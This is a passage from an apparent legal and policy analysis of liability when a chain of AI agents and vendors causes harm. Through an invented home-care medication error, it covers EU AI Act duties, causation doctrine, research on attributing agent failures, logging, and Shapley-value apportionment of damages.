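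The accident could therefore happen without any firm breaching the Act. No rule required the system provider to test the memory service with the backup model, the gateway to announce the switch, or the company to keep a pharmacist involved. *Regulating AI Agents* describes this as a general weakness. Classification depends partly on the use the provider intends, so an agent with serious effects on people may escape the Act's main duties.

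The usual reply is that the Act deliberately concentrates its burdens where risk is greatest. Schnurr worries that duties meant for high-risk systems could spread through shared suppliers to the whole market for digital services. Suppliers might even refuse customers in fields such as medical treatment, where AI could do a lot of good. This is a good argument against requiring a full conformity assessment for every ordering tool, but a weaker one against small duties that would help nearly everyone, such as telling customers when a different model is answering.

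### After the company lets it recommend doses

Suppose the home-care company rewrites the instructions so that the agent also recommends doses. Software that recommends a dose for an individual patient is probably a medical device, and EU law usually requires an outside body to assess software that informs treatment. The agent would then be high-risk, and the company would become its provider because it changed the agent's purpose. The duties would apply from 2 August 2028.

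| Firm | Scheduling aid | Dose recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Home-care company | Deployer with few duties | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system |
| System provider | Provider with few duties | Must help the new provider, unless it opted out |
| Memory vendor, gateway, tool provider | No specific duties | Suppliers that may need a written agreement |
| Model providers | Documentation under Article 53 | The same, and possibly a written agreement |

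The high-risk rules address failures between components. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. Article 15, quoted in *Regulating AI Agents*, requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, including errors from its interaction with people or other systems. Someone would therefore have to consider how a weaker model handles an old record.

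Unfortunately, the provider of the high-risk system would be the home-care company, which is probably the firm least able to test it. The company has a contract with the system provider but none with the memory vendor or the gateway. If the system provider's manual clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the company could not even demand the documentation. The result would be more sensible if the system provider had added the dose feature itself, because it would then be the high-risk provider and the company would have only a deployer's duties.

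A system provider that has excluded high-risk uses might still have to help as a supplier, because Article 25 contains no opt-out from the written agreements. Schnurr thinks this needs clarifying.

The purpose can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Care workers might start asking the agent about doses, or the agent might start suggesting them while processing an order. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its *provider* intends, as shown in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so staff habits probably don't change it. Schnurr describes human resources staff who use a general assistant to compare job candidates, and finds it unclear whether their employer becomes a provider. Schnurr also concludes that the new-purpose rule is poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

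The Commission may narrow some of these duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify which high-risk duties it will limit for certain AI systems in regulated products because product law already protects people at least as well. The limited duties could include those in Article 25.

### When an update changes somebody else's system

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly in that assessment, so that fewer of them count as substantial modifications.

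Schnurr gives an example of four AI systems that different vendors supply to one hospital:

1. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery.
2. System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious if A's score is high.
3. System C watches patients on the ward, with a looser alarm threshold for those whom A rated low-risk.
4. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

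A's vendor then retrains its model on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for such updates, so this is probably not a substantial modification. But A's scores no longer mean what they did when B and C were tested. As a result, C may miss a patient who is getting worse, even though A has improved and nobody has changed C.

Under the Act, each vendor assesses changes to its own system, and nobody clearly has to reassess the four together. Schnurr recommends that official guidance include criteria, examples of changes that do and don't count, and perhaps a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a large one. These additions would make the rule more predictable for a single system, but the hospital's problem would probably remain unless the guidance also specified who must check the four systems together.

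The definition causes a different problem for gateways. Suppose the dose-recommending agent has passed its assessment with a fixed list of backup models, and the gateway then adds an untested one. Any "third party" that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider, so on a literal reading the gateway's operator might become the provider of a medical system it doesn't know exists. An authority would probably avoid that conclusion, perhaps by attributing the change to whoever chose to rely on the gateway.

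### Tools chosen at run time

The rule on written agreements works badly for an agent that picks its own tools. If a high-risk agent calls an online search service during a task, the agent's provider has probably never negotiated with the service's supplier, who may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Schnurr points out that the supplier also can't rely on the open-source exception merely because the service is free to use.

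Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. Each would collect what it needs from its own suppliers and pass the information down the chain. In the home-care case, the gateway would obtain the backup model's details and pass them on. The Act's recitals offer some support for this, since they refer to components that the provider has incorporated into the system.

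This is more practical than asking one firm to find and contract with everybody. But it would leave a search service with no duty, and the information would stop at the first firm that failed to pass it on. Article 25 doesn't say what suppliers owe each other further up the chain, and Schnurr accepts that this needs guidance. The proposal would also suit large suppliers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that included both of Schnurr's reports, although they are not responsible for the contents.

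Under a stricter approach, the provider would have to limit a high-risk agent to tools from firms that have signed an agreement. This would make the agent less flexible, which may be acceptable when it recommends doses.

### Who can insist on an agreement?

Even when two firms know each other, one may be far more powerful. A small system provider can ask a large model provider for test results, but it can hardly threaten to leave if only a few comparable models exist. The large firm can also exclude high-risk uses in its standard terms. Schnurr thinks suppliers should be free to do this unless they knew about and accepted the high-risk use, for example by advertising their product for it.

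Schnurr's main reply is that the market will help, because providers of high-risk systems will prefer suppliers that support their compliance. That seems plausible for memory services and gateways, if customers can switch between them fairly easily, but it is less convincing for the leading models. Schnurr also concedes that unequal power and information may prevent agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it matters most.

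The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. These would save small firms from drafting their own, but a supplier could refuse them.

### The missing guidelines

Guidance from the Commission was supposed to resolve much of this uncertainty. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. Neither seems to have appeared by late November 2026. The draft guidelines on high-risk classification came out on 19 May, after missing a February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

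Uuk reports that in November the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must carry out, and invited comments until 15 January 2027. The same month, an advisory forum set up under the Act discussed AI agents as a possible topic for future work.

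## How can anyone prove which component caused the harm?

To recover damages from a supplier, the home-care patient must prove that the supplier's component helped cause the illness. The invented case gives the facts (an old record, a weaker model and no pharmacist), but a real patient would start with little more than a box of the wrong medicine. Many members of the IMDA group expected proof of causation to be difficult and costly, and some doubted that anyone could find out what had gone wrong inside an agent.

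### The but-for test and NESS

Courts usually start with the but-for test, which requires the claimant to show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's breach. The test works well in the home-care case, where the old medicine went out only because the old record, the weaker model and the missing check combined. Each is a but-for cause, so no firm can deny causation by pointing to the others.

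The test fails when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm alone. In the textbook example, two separate fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Whoever started one fire can say that the house would have burned anyway, so neither fire passes the test. Something similar could happen in an agent. Suppose the bundle had contained two old records, one from the memory vendor and one from a copy that the system provider's application had saved, and either alone would have led the backup model to order the old medicine.

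The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and later the tort scholar Richard Wright, developed a test for such cases. Wright's version is called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition C is a cause of a result if some set S of conditions that actually existed meets two requirements:

- S was sufficient for the result.
- S without C would not have been sufficient.

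With two old records in the bundle, the vendor's record, the backup model's mistake and the missing pharmacist form a set sufficient to cause the harm. The other two conditions are not enough without the vendor's record, so that record is a cause. The saved copy is also a cause, because it can take the place of the vendor's record in the set. The Restatement (Third) of Torts reaches a similar result for the two fires by treating each independently sufficient act as a cause. In the original case, with only one old record, NESS and the but-for test give the same answer.

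Under the NESS test, the ordering interface is also a cause, since no order could go out without it. That alone does not make the tool provider liable, because the patient must still link the harm to a breach or a defect.

The test gives less guidance about safeguards that would have failed anyway. Suppose the gateway sent no notice of the switch, but the application would have ignored one. The gateway's operator can argue that a notice would have made no difference, and the system provider can argue that there was no notice to ignore. Whether either party's failure counts as a cause depends on which conditions go into the set, and scholars disagree about how to choose them.

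### When nobody can tell which firm it was

Sometimes the test is clear but the facts are beyond recovery. Courts have relaxed the rules of proof for a few such situations.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could say whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the two hunters, making each liable unless he could show he had not caused the injury.

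This rule would suit some agent chains. Suppose the memory vendor and the system provider both carelessly let their copies of the record go out of date, and no log shows which copy reached the model. The patient would be in much the same position as the injured hunter, and the burden of proof would fall on the firms that could have kept the log. *Summers* applies only if both firms were careless, so it would not help the patient if one copy was out of date through nobody's fault.

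*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that many companies sold to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would be liable in proportion to its own share unless it showed that it had not made those pills.

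Market share worked as a stand-in for probability because the pills were interchangeable, but AI components are not. The home-care agent used one memory vendor, which is named in a contract, and that vendor's market share doesn't show whether its service returned an old record. If the gateway's logs did not show which backup model had answered, the gateway's routing rules would be a better guide than market share.

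In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after more than one employer carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Medical science could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk.

*Fairchild* might help people harmed by a chain of agents, since many firms in the chain increase the risk, but the home-care case looks more like *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), which the Lords did not overrule in *Fairchild*. In *Wilsher*, a premature baby received too much oxygen and lost most of his sight, but four other conditions could also have caused the loss, and the Lords refused to relax the causation test. As in *Wilsher*, the possible causes in the home-care case (an old record, a weaker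 model and a missing check) work in different ways. An English court might also have less sympathy for a claimant who lacks proof because a log was deleted than for one who lacks it because of the limits of science.

Shifting the burden of proof to the defendants, as in *Summers*, is therefore the best fit of the three. In the EU, the presumptions in the new product liability directive may have some of the same effect.

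### Asking a model to find the fault

If logs do exist, somebody has to read them. Researchers have been trying to automate this since 2025, when *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

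This is a but-for test with a tie-break. The tie-break is reasonable for debugging, but it has no counterpart in tort law, where a later careless act can be just as much a cause as an earlier one.

The labelling took the experts about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their cases. Language models did badly at the same task. Zhang and colleagues had them read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

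Accuracy has improved a lot since then. Three methods from October 2026 are *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | How it works | Correct step on Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| DeFA | Links each step to the earlier steps it used, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects | 52.7% |
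| BLADE | Picks out important handoffs and checks whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully | 54.0% for teams that an algorithm assembled, 31.0% for a hand-built system |
| ReCast | Trains a small network on a language model's internal activity while it processes the log | 45.4% and 33.3% for the same two groups |

DeFA also identified the right agent in 72.3% of the logs. Part of the progress comes from better models. When Deng and colleagues ran the 2025 halving method with current models, it found the right step in up to 37.5% of cases.

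BLADE's design is the most relevant to liability because it separates introducing an error from passing one on. In one of its examples, a piece of code correctly finds that, of the US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. An agent that then repeats "Quincy" is passing on the error, since it accurately reports what it was given.

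Scores on other benchmarks are much higher but deserve less trust. ReCast finds 91.4% of the errors in a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted a mistake into each run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserted mistakes can leave traces in the wording. In runs from two systems, a simple word-counting classifier found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps, even though it processed each step's reasoning separately and so could not have compared a claim with earlier evidence.

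There may also be no single right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled 289 logs independently and disagreed about which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have tackled the task. But annotators of 486 failures for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) agreed closely on customer-service tasks (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) and fairly well on long programming tasks (0.67). Agreement is probably easier where the rules of the task are explicit, as they are in ordering medicine.

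A method that finds the right step about half the time can help an investigator decide where to look, but it can't settle a case that depends on showing what probably happened. Jin and colleagues also consider only models' actions as possible causes, which would exclude an outdated record from a memory service. *TRACE* (2026) comes closer to the home-care case by planting faults in the documents that agents rely on. In one test, an instruction file lists an old limit of $50,000 for routine payments instead of the current $25,000, and a $45,000 invoice goes to the wrong department. This approach would still miss the home-care company's decision to turn off pharmacist approval, because the company made it before the run began.

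### Running the failure again

A transcript shows what came before the harm, but not what would have happened without the suspected cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should test the claim by restoring the system to its state when the suspected cause occurred, changing only that cause and letting the agent continue.

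This *counterfactual replay* could answer the main questions in the home-care case. An expert could give the backup model the same bundle with the current record, or give the usual model the same bundle with the old record. To prove causation, the patient only has to show that the usual model would probably have caught the care note. The patient does not have to explain why the backup model missed it, which could be hard. Hilbert counts proving fault inside an opaque model among the gaps in existing law, and the IMDA group noted that nobody can say exactly how much training data a model needs.

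In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested replay on 62 failures in a simulated online shop. A diagnosing model read each failed run and replaced one action, and the original agent then continued from that point five times. As a placebo, the researchers also replayed the agent's original action five times, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When they replayed unchanged actions at random points, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. An expert who changed one component and saw the agent succeed could therefore easily be wrong to conclude that the component caused the failure.

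The best diagnosing model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. No model could repair five of the failures with a single change. In another case, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43 of 44. Rewriting the email led to success in all five reruns, compared with one of five with the placebo. Making the agent look up a particular order at step 34 worked in three of five reruns, compared with none with the placebo. A change at either step could therefore have prevented the failure, and Canale and Soulis caution that an effective repair is not necessarily made at the original cause.

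Testing one step at a time also misleads when two faults cause harm only together. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added. In Shah's artificial test, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the figures imply that each does so 30% of the time when the agent decides again:

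1. If the agent repeats both decisions, the run fails 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).
2. If one step is fixed at its original bad outcome, the run fails 30% of the time.
3. If both are fixed, it always fails.

Adding the first step's bad outcome raises the failure rate by 21 points if it is added before the second step's (9% to 30%) and by 70 points if it is added after (30% to 100%), an average of 45.5. The second step gets the same score, so together they account for the whole 91-point increase. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps. In the home-care case, such a calculation could treat the old record and the weaker model as joint causes, although a court would not have to divide the loss in the same proportions.

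#### Why a rerun may not match the original

Hosted models can give different answers to the same input. Shah explains that this happens even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the arithmetic varies with how many requests the provider processes together.

The software around the model can also behave differently in a rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each one using fixed instructions instead of a model. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. But five copies of the same state always matched each other. The snapshots had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. The final result was the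 same in all cases, so such differences don't always matter. Still, an expert who reran an incident five times and got five identical runs might have reproduced the wrong events.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried to reconstruct 71 failed runs by executing the recorded code again. With the declared settings, 42 matched on every check. When the researchers reset the random numbers before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were trivial, such as a different expiry time in a message. But two reconstructions of one run passed every check while holding different login credentials, and a later command worked in one and failed in the other.

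Because of this variation, rerunning a hosted model usually shows how often it produces a given result. If the usual model catches the contradiction in 90 of 100 attempts with the saved bundle, a court could conclude that the model would probably have caught it on the day. If it succeeds in only 40, the but-for test fails, even if the backup model never succeeds and the switch clearly increased the risk.

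The expert also needs the same model version. Providers update and withdraw models, and a claim may come years later. Tests on a newer version are weak evidence about the old one. A court order to preserve the old version would help only if it came in time.

### A model's written reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text, like an agent's later explanations, may not match what produced the action. The IMDA group noted that more reliable methods may require examining the model's internal workings, which would complicate proof.

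The agent's written reasoning still helps in finding errors. Xu and Gao asked three models to find errors inserted in one set of runs. The models succeeded in 56% to 59% of cases when they could see the reasoning, and their success rates were 42 to 46 percentage points lower when they could not. Some of that benefit may come from how the errors were inserted.

A model's written reasoning is most useful as evidence of what information the model had. If the backup model wrote "the care note mentions a change, but the record is authoritative", the note must have reached it, and the memory vendor could no longer blame a missing note. The sentence would be weaker evidence that the model ordered the old medicine *because* it relied on the record. An expert could test that by removing the record's date or source and running the model again. Reasoning written before the action deserves more weight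 than an explanation requested afterwards, like the one in the PocketOS case. Some providers hide the full text from customers, so the patient may need a court order to see it.

### What a usable trace must record

Replay and automated diagnosis both depend on a trace, a linked record of what passed between components. Srinivasan argues that at each handoff between agents it should show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Applied to the home-care order, with the extra details an expert would need for a replay, the trace might look like this:

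| Handoff | What to record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Care worker to application | User, time, request, approval setting in force | Home-care company, system provider |
| Memory service to application | Query, text returned, version and date of the record | Memory vendor; the system provider has the text |
| Application to gateway | The complete bundle, including the system prompt | System provider, gateway |
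| Gateway to model | Model requested, model and version used, settings, reason for any switch | Gateway, model provider |
| Model to application | Output, proposed tool call, any filtering | Model provider, gateway, system provider |
| Application to pharmacist | What the pharmacist saw and decided, or that nobody checked | Home-care company, system provider |
| Application to ordering tool | Credential used, order, reply | System provider, tool provider |

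No firm holds every part, so the records need a common label. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, gives each request an identifier that can travel with it from one service to the next. Srinivasan notes that the project has also published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls. These have separate fields for the model that a program requested and the model that produced the response, a difference the home-care company could not see. Firms choose whether to use the conventions, and recording the text of prompts and outputs is optional, so a firm could follow them and still have no copy of the bundle.

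A trace must also show who acted. Railway could not tell from the token used in the PocketOS deletion whether a person, a script or an AI agent had issued the command. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative that made agent identity and authentication a research priority. According to Srinivasan, a NIST concept paper describes how existing identity management standards could be adapted to agents. A verified identity would link an action to an agent and its developer, but it would not establish that the developer was at fault.

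#### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that help identify risks and substantial modifications or are needed to monitor the system. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, which must be at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

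These duties would do little for the home-care patient, because the agent is probably not high-risk and the rules do not apply yet. Six months is short compared with the three years a victim has to sue under the EU's product liability directive. The Act also does not require the memory vendor, the gateway and the system provider to record events in a form that anyone can combine.

### The case against recording everything

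A complete trace of the home-care order would contain the patient's medical history, and several firms might each keep a copy. EU data protection law limits what personal data firms may keep and for how long. A large store of traces is also a target for attackers, one of whom found credentials in Cursor's old session records.

As a compromise, each firm can keep a *hash*, a short code computed from the text, while only one firm stores the text itself. If the memory vendor's hash for the record it sent matches the system provider's hash for the record it received, nobody altered the text on the way. But a hash can't replace the text in a replay, and someone could work out the text of a short, predictable record by hashing likely candidates until one matched.

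Suppliers also worry about trade secrets, since a trace may reveal system prompts, routing rules or filters. This gives a court good reason to restrict who sees the records, but suppliers should still keep them. A neutral expert could check whether the gateway followed its routing rules without showing the rules to the memory vendor.

Whether cost is a serious objection depends on what firms have to do. Automated diagnosis is cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE analysed 1,228 failed runs for about $1.90. Storing every bundle for years costs more, and a faithful replay needs working copies of all the components, with a simulated pharmacy so that no real medicine is sent out. The expense may be worthwhile for a claim of €900,000 but not for a lost hotel booking. Firms could keep full traces for actions that might injure someone and shorter records for the rest.

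Finally, most of the evidence comes from firms that might have to pay. A memory vendor could delete an embarrassing entry, or design its logs to omit a record's age. Comparing logs between firms offers some protection, because the vendor's log of what it sent should match the system provider's log of what it received. Firms can also deposit hashes of their log entries with an outside party as events happen, which makes later changes detectable. Neither method reveals an event that nobody recorded, and when only one firm has the information, such as the gateway's reason for switching models, there is no second log to compare.

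## How can the loss be divided among the firms?

Suppose the patient's evidence is good enough, and a court holds the memory vendor, the gateway's operator and the home-care company liable for the €900,000. (The system provider may well be liable too, but is left out here to keep the arithmetic simple.) The court must then decide how much each firm ends up paying. The IMDA group pointed out that even a court that knows all the facts may not know how to divide the blame. Firms can agree on their shares by contract, but the memory vendor and the gateway's operator have no contract with each other.

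### The rules that courts use

Equal shares are the simplest rule. Each firm would pay €300,000, and the court would not have to measure anything. Under comparative fault, the court assigns each firm a percentage of the loss according to how badly it behaved. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, write that claims for contribution usually follow one of these two rules.

A court can also divide the loss mainly by how much of it each firm caused, as under Germany's product liability bill. French law mixes the approaches, as Bruno Deffains explains in a 2022 introduction to *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016). If any of the liable parties was at fault, their shares depend on the seriousness of the fault and its causal role. If none was, they depend on causal role, and courts divide the loss equally only as a last resort.

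The fourth option is to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. US courts can do this through indemnity, which *Tortfest* (Dillbary 2013) describes as moving the whole burden from one liable party to another that was better placed to avoid the accident.

*Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) found that common law courts used many different rules to divide damages, with a lot of confusion about which to apply when.

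### Working out causal shares

If we measure each firm's causal contribution by how much smaller the loss would have been if that firm had taken care, the contributions add up to more than the loss. The vendor and the company would each be responsible for €900,000 and the gateway for €600,000, a total of €2.4 million for a loss of €900,000.

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, solve this with the Shapley value, the same averaging method that Shah applied to the steps of an agent's run. They start from *potential damage*, the loss that a group of firms would have caused if all the others had taken care:

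| Firms that fail | Potential damage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alone | €0 | The other safeguards work |
| Memory vendor and gateway | €0 | The pharmacist catches the old medicine |
| Gateway and home-care company | €0 | The record is correct |
| Memory vendor and home-care company | €300,000 | The usual model catches the conflict, but the patient has to wait |
| All three | €900,000 | The patient takes the old medicine |

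Firm *i*'s share is then:

share of *i* = Σ [(*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

The sum covers every group *S* that includes firm *i*. *v*(*S*) is the group's potential damage, *s* is the number of firms in it, and *n* is the number of firms altogether. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the result an average over all the orders in which the firms could have failed. For the three firms:

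1. The gateway adds damage only when it joins both of the others. The weight is 1/3 and the added damage is €600,000, so its share is €200,000.
2. The memory vendor adds €300,000 when it joins the company alone (weight 1/6) and €900,000 when it joins both (weight 1/3). Its share is €50,000 + €300,000 = €350,000.
3. The home-care company's figures are the same as the vendor's, so its share is also €350,000.

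A quicker way to calculate the shares is to split each part of the loss equally among the firms needed to cause it. Two firms were enough to cause the first €300,000, so those two split it in half. The other €600,000 needed all three, so it is split in thirds. Game theorists call these parts Harsanyi dividends, and *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) uses them to characterise several ways of dividing a total.

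Judge Learned Hand divided a loss in this way in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), before Shapley published his formula. In January 1944, workers from a tug checked the mooring lines of a group of barges in New York harbour. The barges then broke loose, and one of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the *Anna C* afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank with its cargo of flour.

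Hand held the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug responsible for the collision, so they split its cost equally. The barge's owner shared the blame for the sinking, because an attendant on board would have called for help. All three firms therefore split the cost of the sinking equally.

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with three attractive properties, as the economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985: the shares add up to the loss, firms that contribute equally to the damage pay equally, and a firm's payment doesn't fall unless the damage it adds to some group falls. Ferey and Dehez also propose a fairness test, under which no group of firms should pay less than the damage it would have caused without the others, or more than it added to the damage. In the home-care case, the test mainly caps the gateway's share at €600,000, so an equal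 split also passes.

The second property is the most doubtful. The vendor and the company contribute equally to the damage, but many people would want the company to pay more because it deliberately removed a safeguard, whereas the vendor had at least disclosed that its records could lag.

### Adding fault to causation

Under the US Restatement on apportionment of liability, the court first divides the damage by cause, as far as it can, and then divides each part by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that this method is equivalent to a Shapley value that weights each firm by its fault.

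They find the same reasoning in an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was vulnerable after childhood polio, fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank paid her £165,953 and claimed contribution from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 of this to the fall, and the bank had to bear that part alone. The court put 25% of the remaining £112,008 on the bank, because it had brought her into the doctors' care, and 75% on the trust. The bank therefore bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006.

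Suppose the court in the home-care case puts 50% of the fault on the company and 25% on each of the others. The company and the vendor then split the first €300,000 two to one, and all three split the rest 50/25/25. The table compares this split with the results under the other rules. Its last row assumes that the company was the firm best placed to prevent the harm.

| Rule | Memory vendor | Gateway | Home-care company |
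|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Fault alone | €225,000 | €225,000 | €450,000 |
| Causation alone (Shapley value) | €350,000 | €200,000 | €350,000 |
| Causation, then fault | €250,000 | €150,000 | €500,000 |
| Ability to prevent | €0 | €0 | €900,000 |

The two-step method also prevents a firm from unfairly paying for more loss than it caused, which can happen when the loss is divided by fault alone. If the court assigned 70% of the fault to the gateway's operator, dividing the whole €900,000 by fault would make the operator pay €630,000, although the switch caused at most €600,000 of the loss. Under the two-step method, the operator would pay 70% of €600,000, or €420,000.

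### If the memory vendor has only €50,000

Suppose that the court uses the unweighted Shapley shares and the memory vendor can pay only €50,000 of its €350,000. Under several liability, the patient receives €50,000 from the vendor, €200,000 from the gateway's operator and €350,000 from the company, which leaves €300,000 of the €900,000 loss uncompensated. Under joint and several liability, the other two firms pay the missing €300,000 and the patient recovers the full amount.

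If the gateway's operator and the company split the vendor's unpaid share in proportion to what they already owe, the operator pays about €109,000 more and the company about €191,000 more. The operator would object that some of that share belongs to the first €300,000, which the gateway did nothing to cause, and that it had no say in choosing the vendor. The system provider would have less reason to complain because it chose the vendor. The best argument for making the solvent firms pay is that the patient chose none of the firms involved.

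Joint and several liability does not always protect the patient from a firm's insolvency, though. Kornhauser and Revesz point out that a victim may win only against the firm that can't pay. They also show that the rule can be hard on firms with small shares of the fault. In their example, two solvent firms are 25% and 75% at fault for a $100 loss, and the victim has an independent 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability, the firms pay $12.50 and $37.50 on average. Under joint and several liability, they pay $31.25 and $43.75, because a firm that loses alone must pay the full $100.

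The choice of rule also affects settlements. Kornhauser and Revesz consider two equally responsible firms, a $100 claim and no legal costs. The victim has a 50% chance of winning against each firm, and any settlement with one is deducted from the claim against the other. If the outcomes of the two claims are independent, suing both firms is worth $75 under joint and several liability. Settling with one for $37.50 leaves a $62.50 claim against the other, worth $31.25. The total is then only $68.75, so the victim would rather sue both. But if the same issue decides both claims, suing both is worth only $50, and settling with one firm for even $10 raises the total to $55.

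An AI case is likely to contain some issues that affect every claim, such as whether the old medicine made the patient ill, and others that mainly affect one, such as whether the gateway should have announced the switch. The more the case depends on each firm's separate conduct, the harder it will probably be to settle.

### How much care does the law expect?

Before a court divides a loss by fault, it has to decide who was at fault. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand used a formula to decide whether the barge's owner should have had an attendant on board. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss. A firm is careless if it omits a precaution for which *B* < *P* × *L*. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* is better understood as the amount by which the precaution reduces that probability.

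Pharmacist approval costs the home-care company €20,000 a year. Its value depends on how careful the memory vendor is:

| | Yearly risk without approval | Yearly risk with approval | Expected saving | Does care require approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor takes no extra care | 4% | 1% | 3% × €900,000 = €27,000 | Yes |
| Vendor takes extra care | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% × €900,000 = €4,500 | No |

The company can therefore say that it expected a reliable record, and the vendor can say that it expected a pharmacist to check the order. If each relies on the other and neither takes care, the risk stays at 4%.

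Hand's opinion suggests that a firm should have to show it had good reason to rely on another firm's precautions. Tugs were constantly moving barges in a hurry around a crowded harbour, and Hand thought the barge's owner could have expected some of that work to be done without adequate care. The home-care company may never have heard of the memory vendor, so it can hardly claim to have relied on the vendor's care.

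The formula looks more precise than it is. Nobody knows the yearly risk of a wrong order to within a percentage point, and Hand didn't put figures on his three variables. He also declined to set a general rule about attendants, because the danger varied with the place and time.

### Why sharing the loss can weaken care

Approval would save €27,000 a year in expected losses, but only part of that saving goes to the company. If it expects to pay only its €350,000 share after an accident, approval saves it 3% × €350,000, or €10,500. That is less than the €20,000 cost, so a company that cared only about money would leave approval off.

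When a loss is divided among several firms, each firm's share may be too small to justify paying to prevent the loss. Economists call this dilution of liability. In one of Dillbary's examples, a gas supplier could prevent a $100 loss with a $60 detector, or a restaurant owner could prevent it with a $70 fire extinguisher. If each expects to pay $50 of the loss, neither buys anything.

Kornhauser and Revesz show that negligence combined with joint and several liability can solve the problem if the firms are solvent and courts set the right standard of care. If only one firm is careless, it owes the victim all of the extra loss it causes, so it would lose money by being careless. The firms would not all remain careless either, because together they would owe more than they saved. Under several liability, however, a careless firm pays only its own share, and the victim cannot recover a careful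 firm's share.

Strict liability does not solve the problem, because careful firms also have to pay. Each firm could instead pay for all the damage its own care would have prevented, which gives every firm the right incentive. But in the home-care case the firms would then pay the €2.4 million calculated earlier, and somebody would have to receive the extra €1.5 million. Ferey and Dehez think such overpayment could seem unfair. They suggest using incentives to choose among the divisions that pass their fairness test.

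### The cheapest cost avoider

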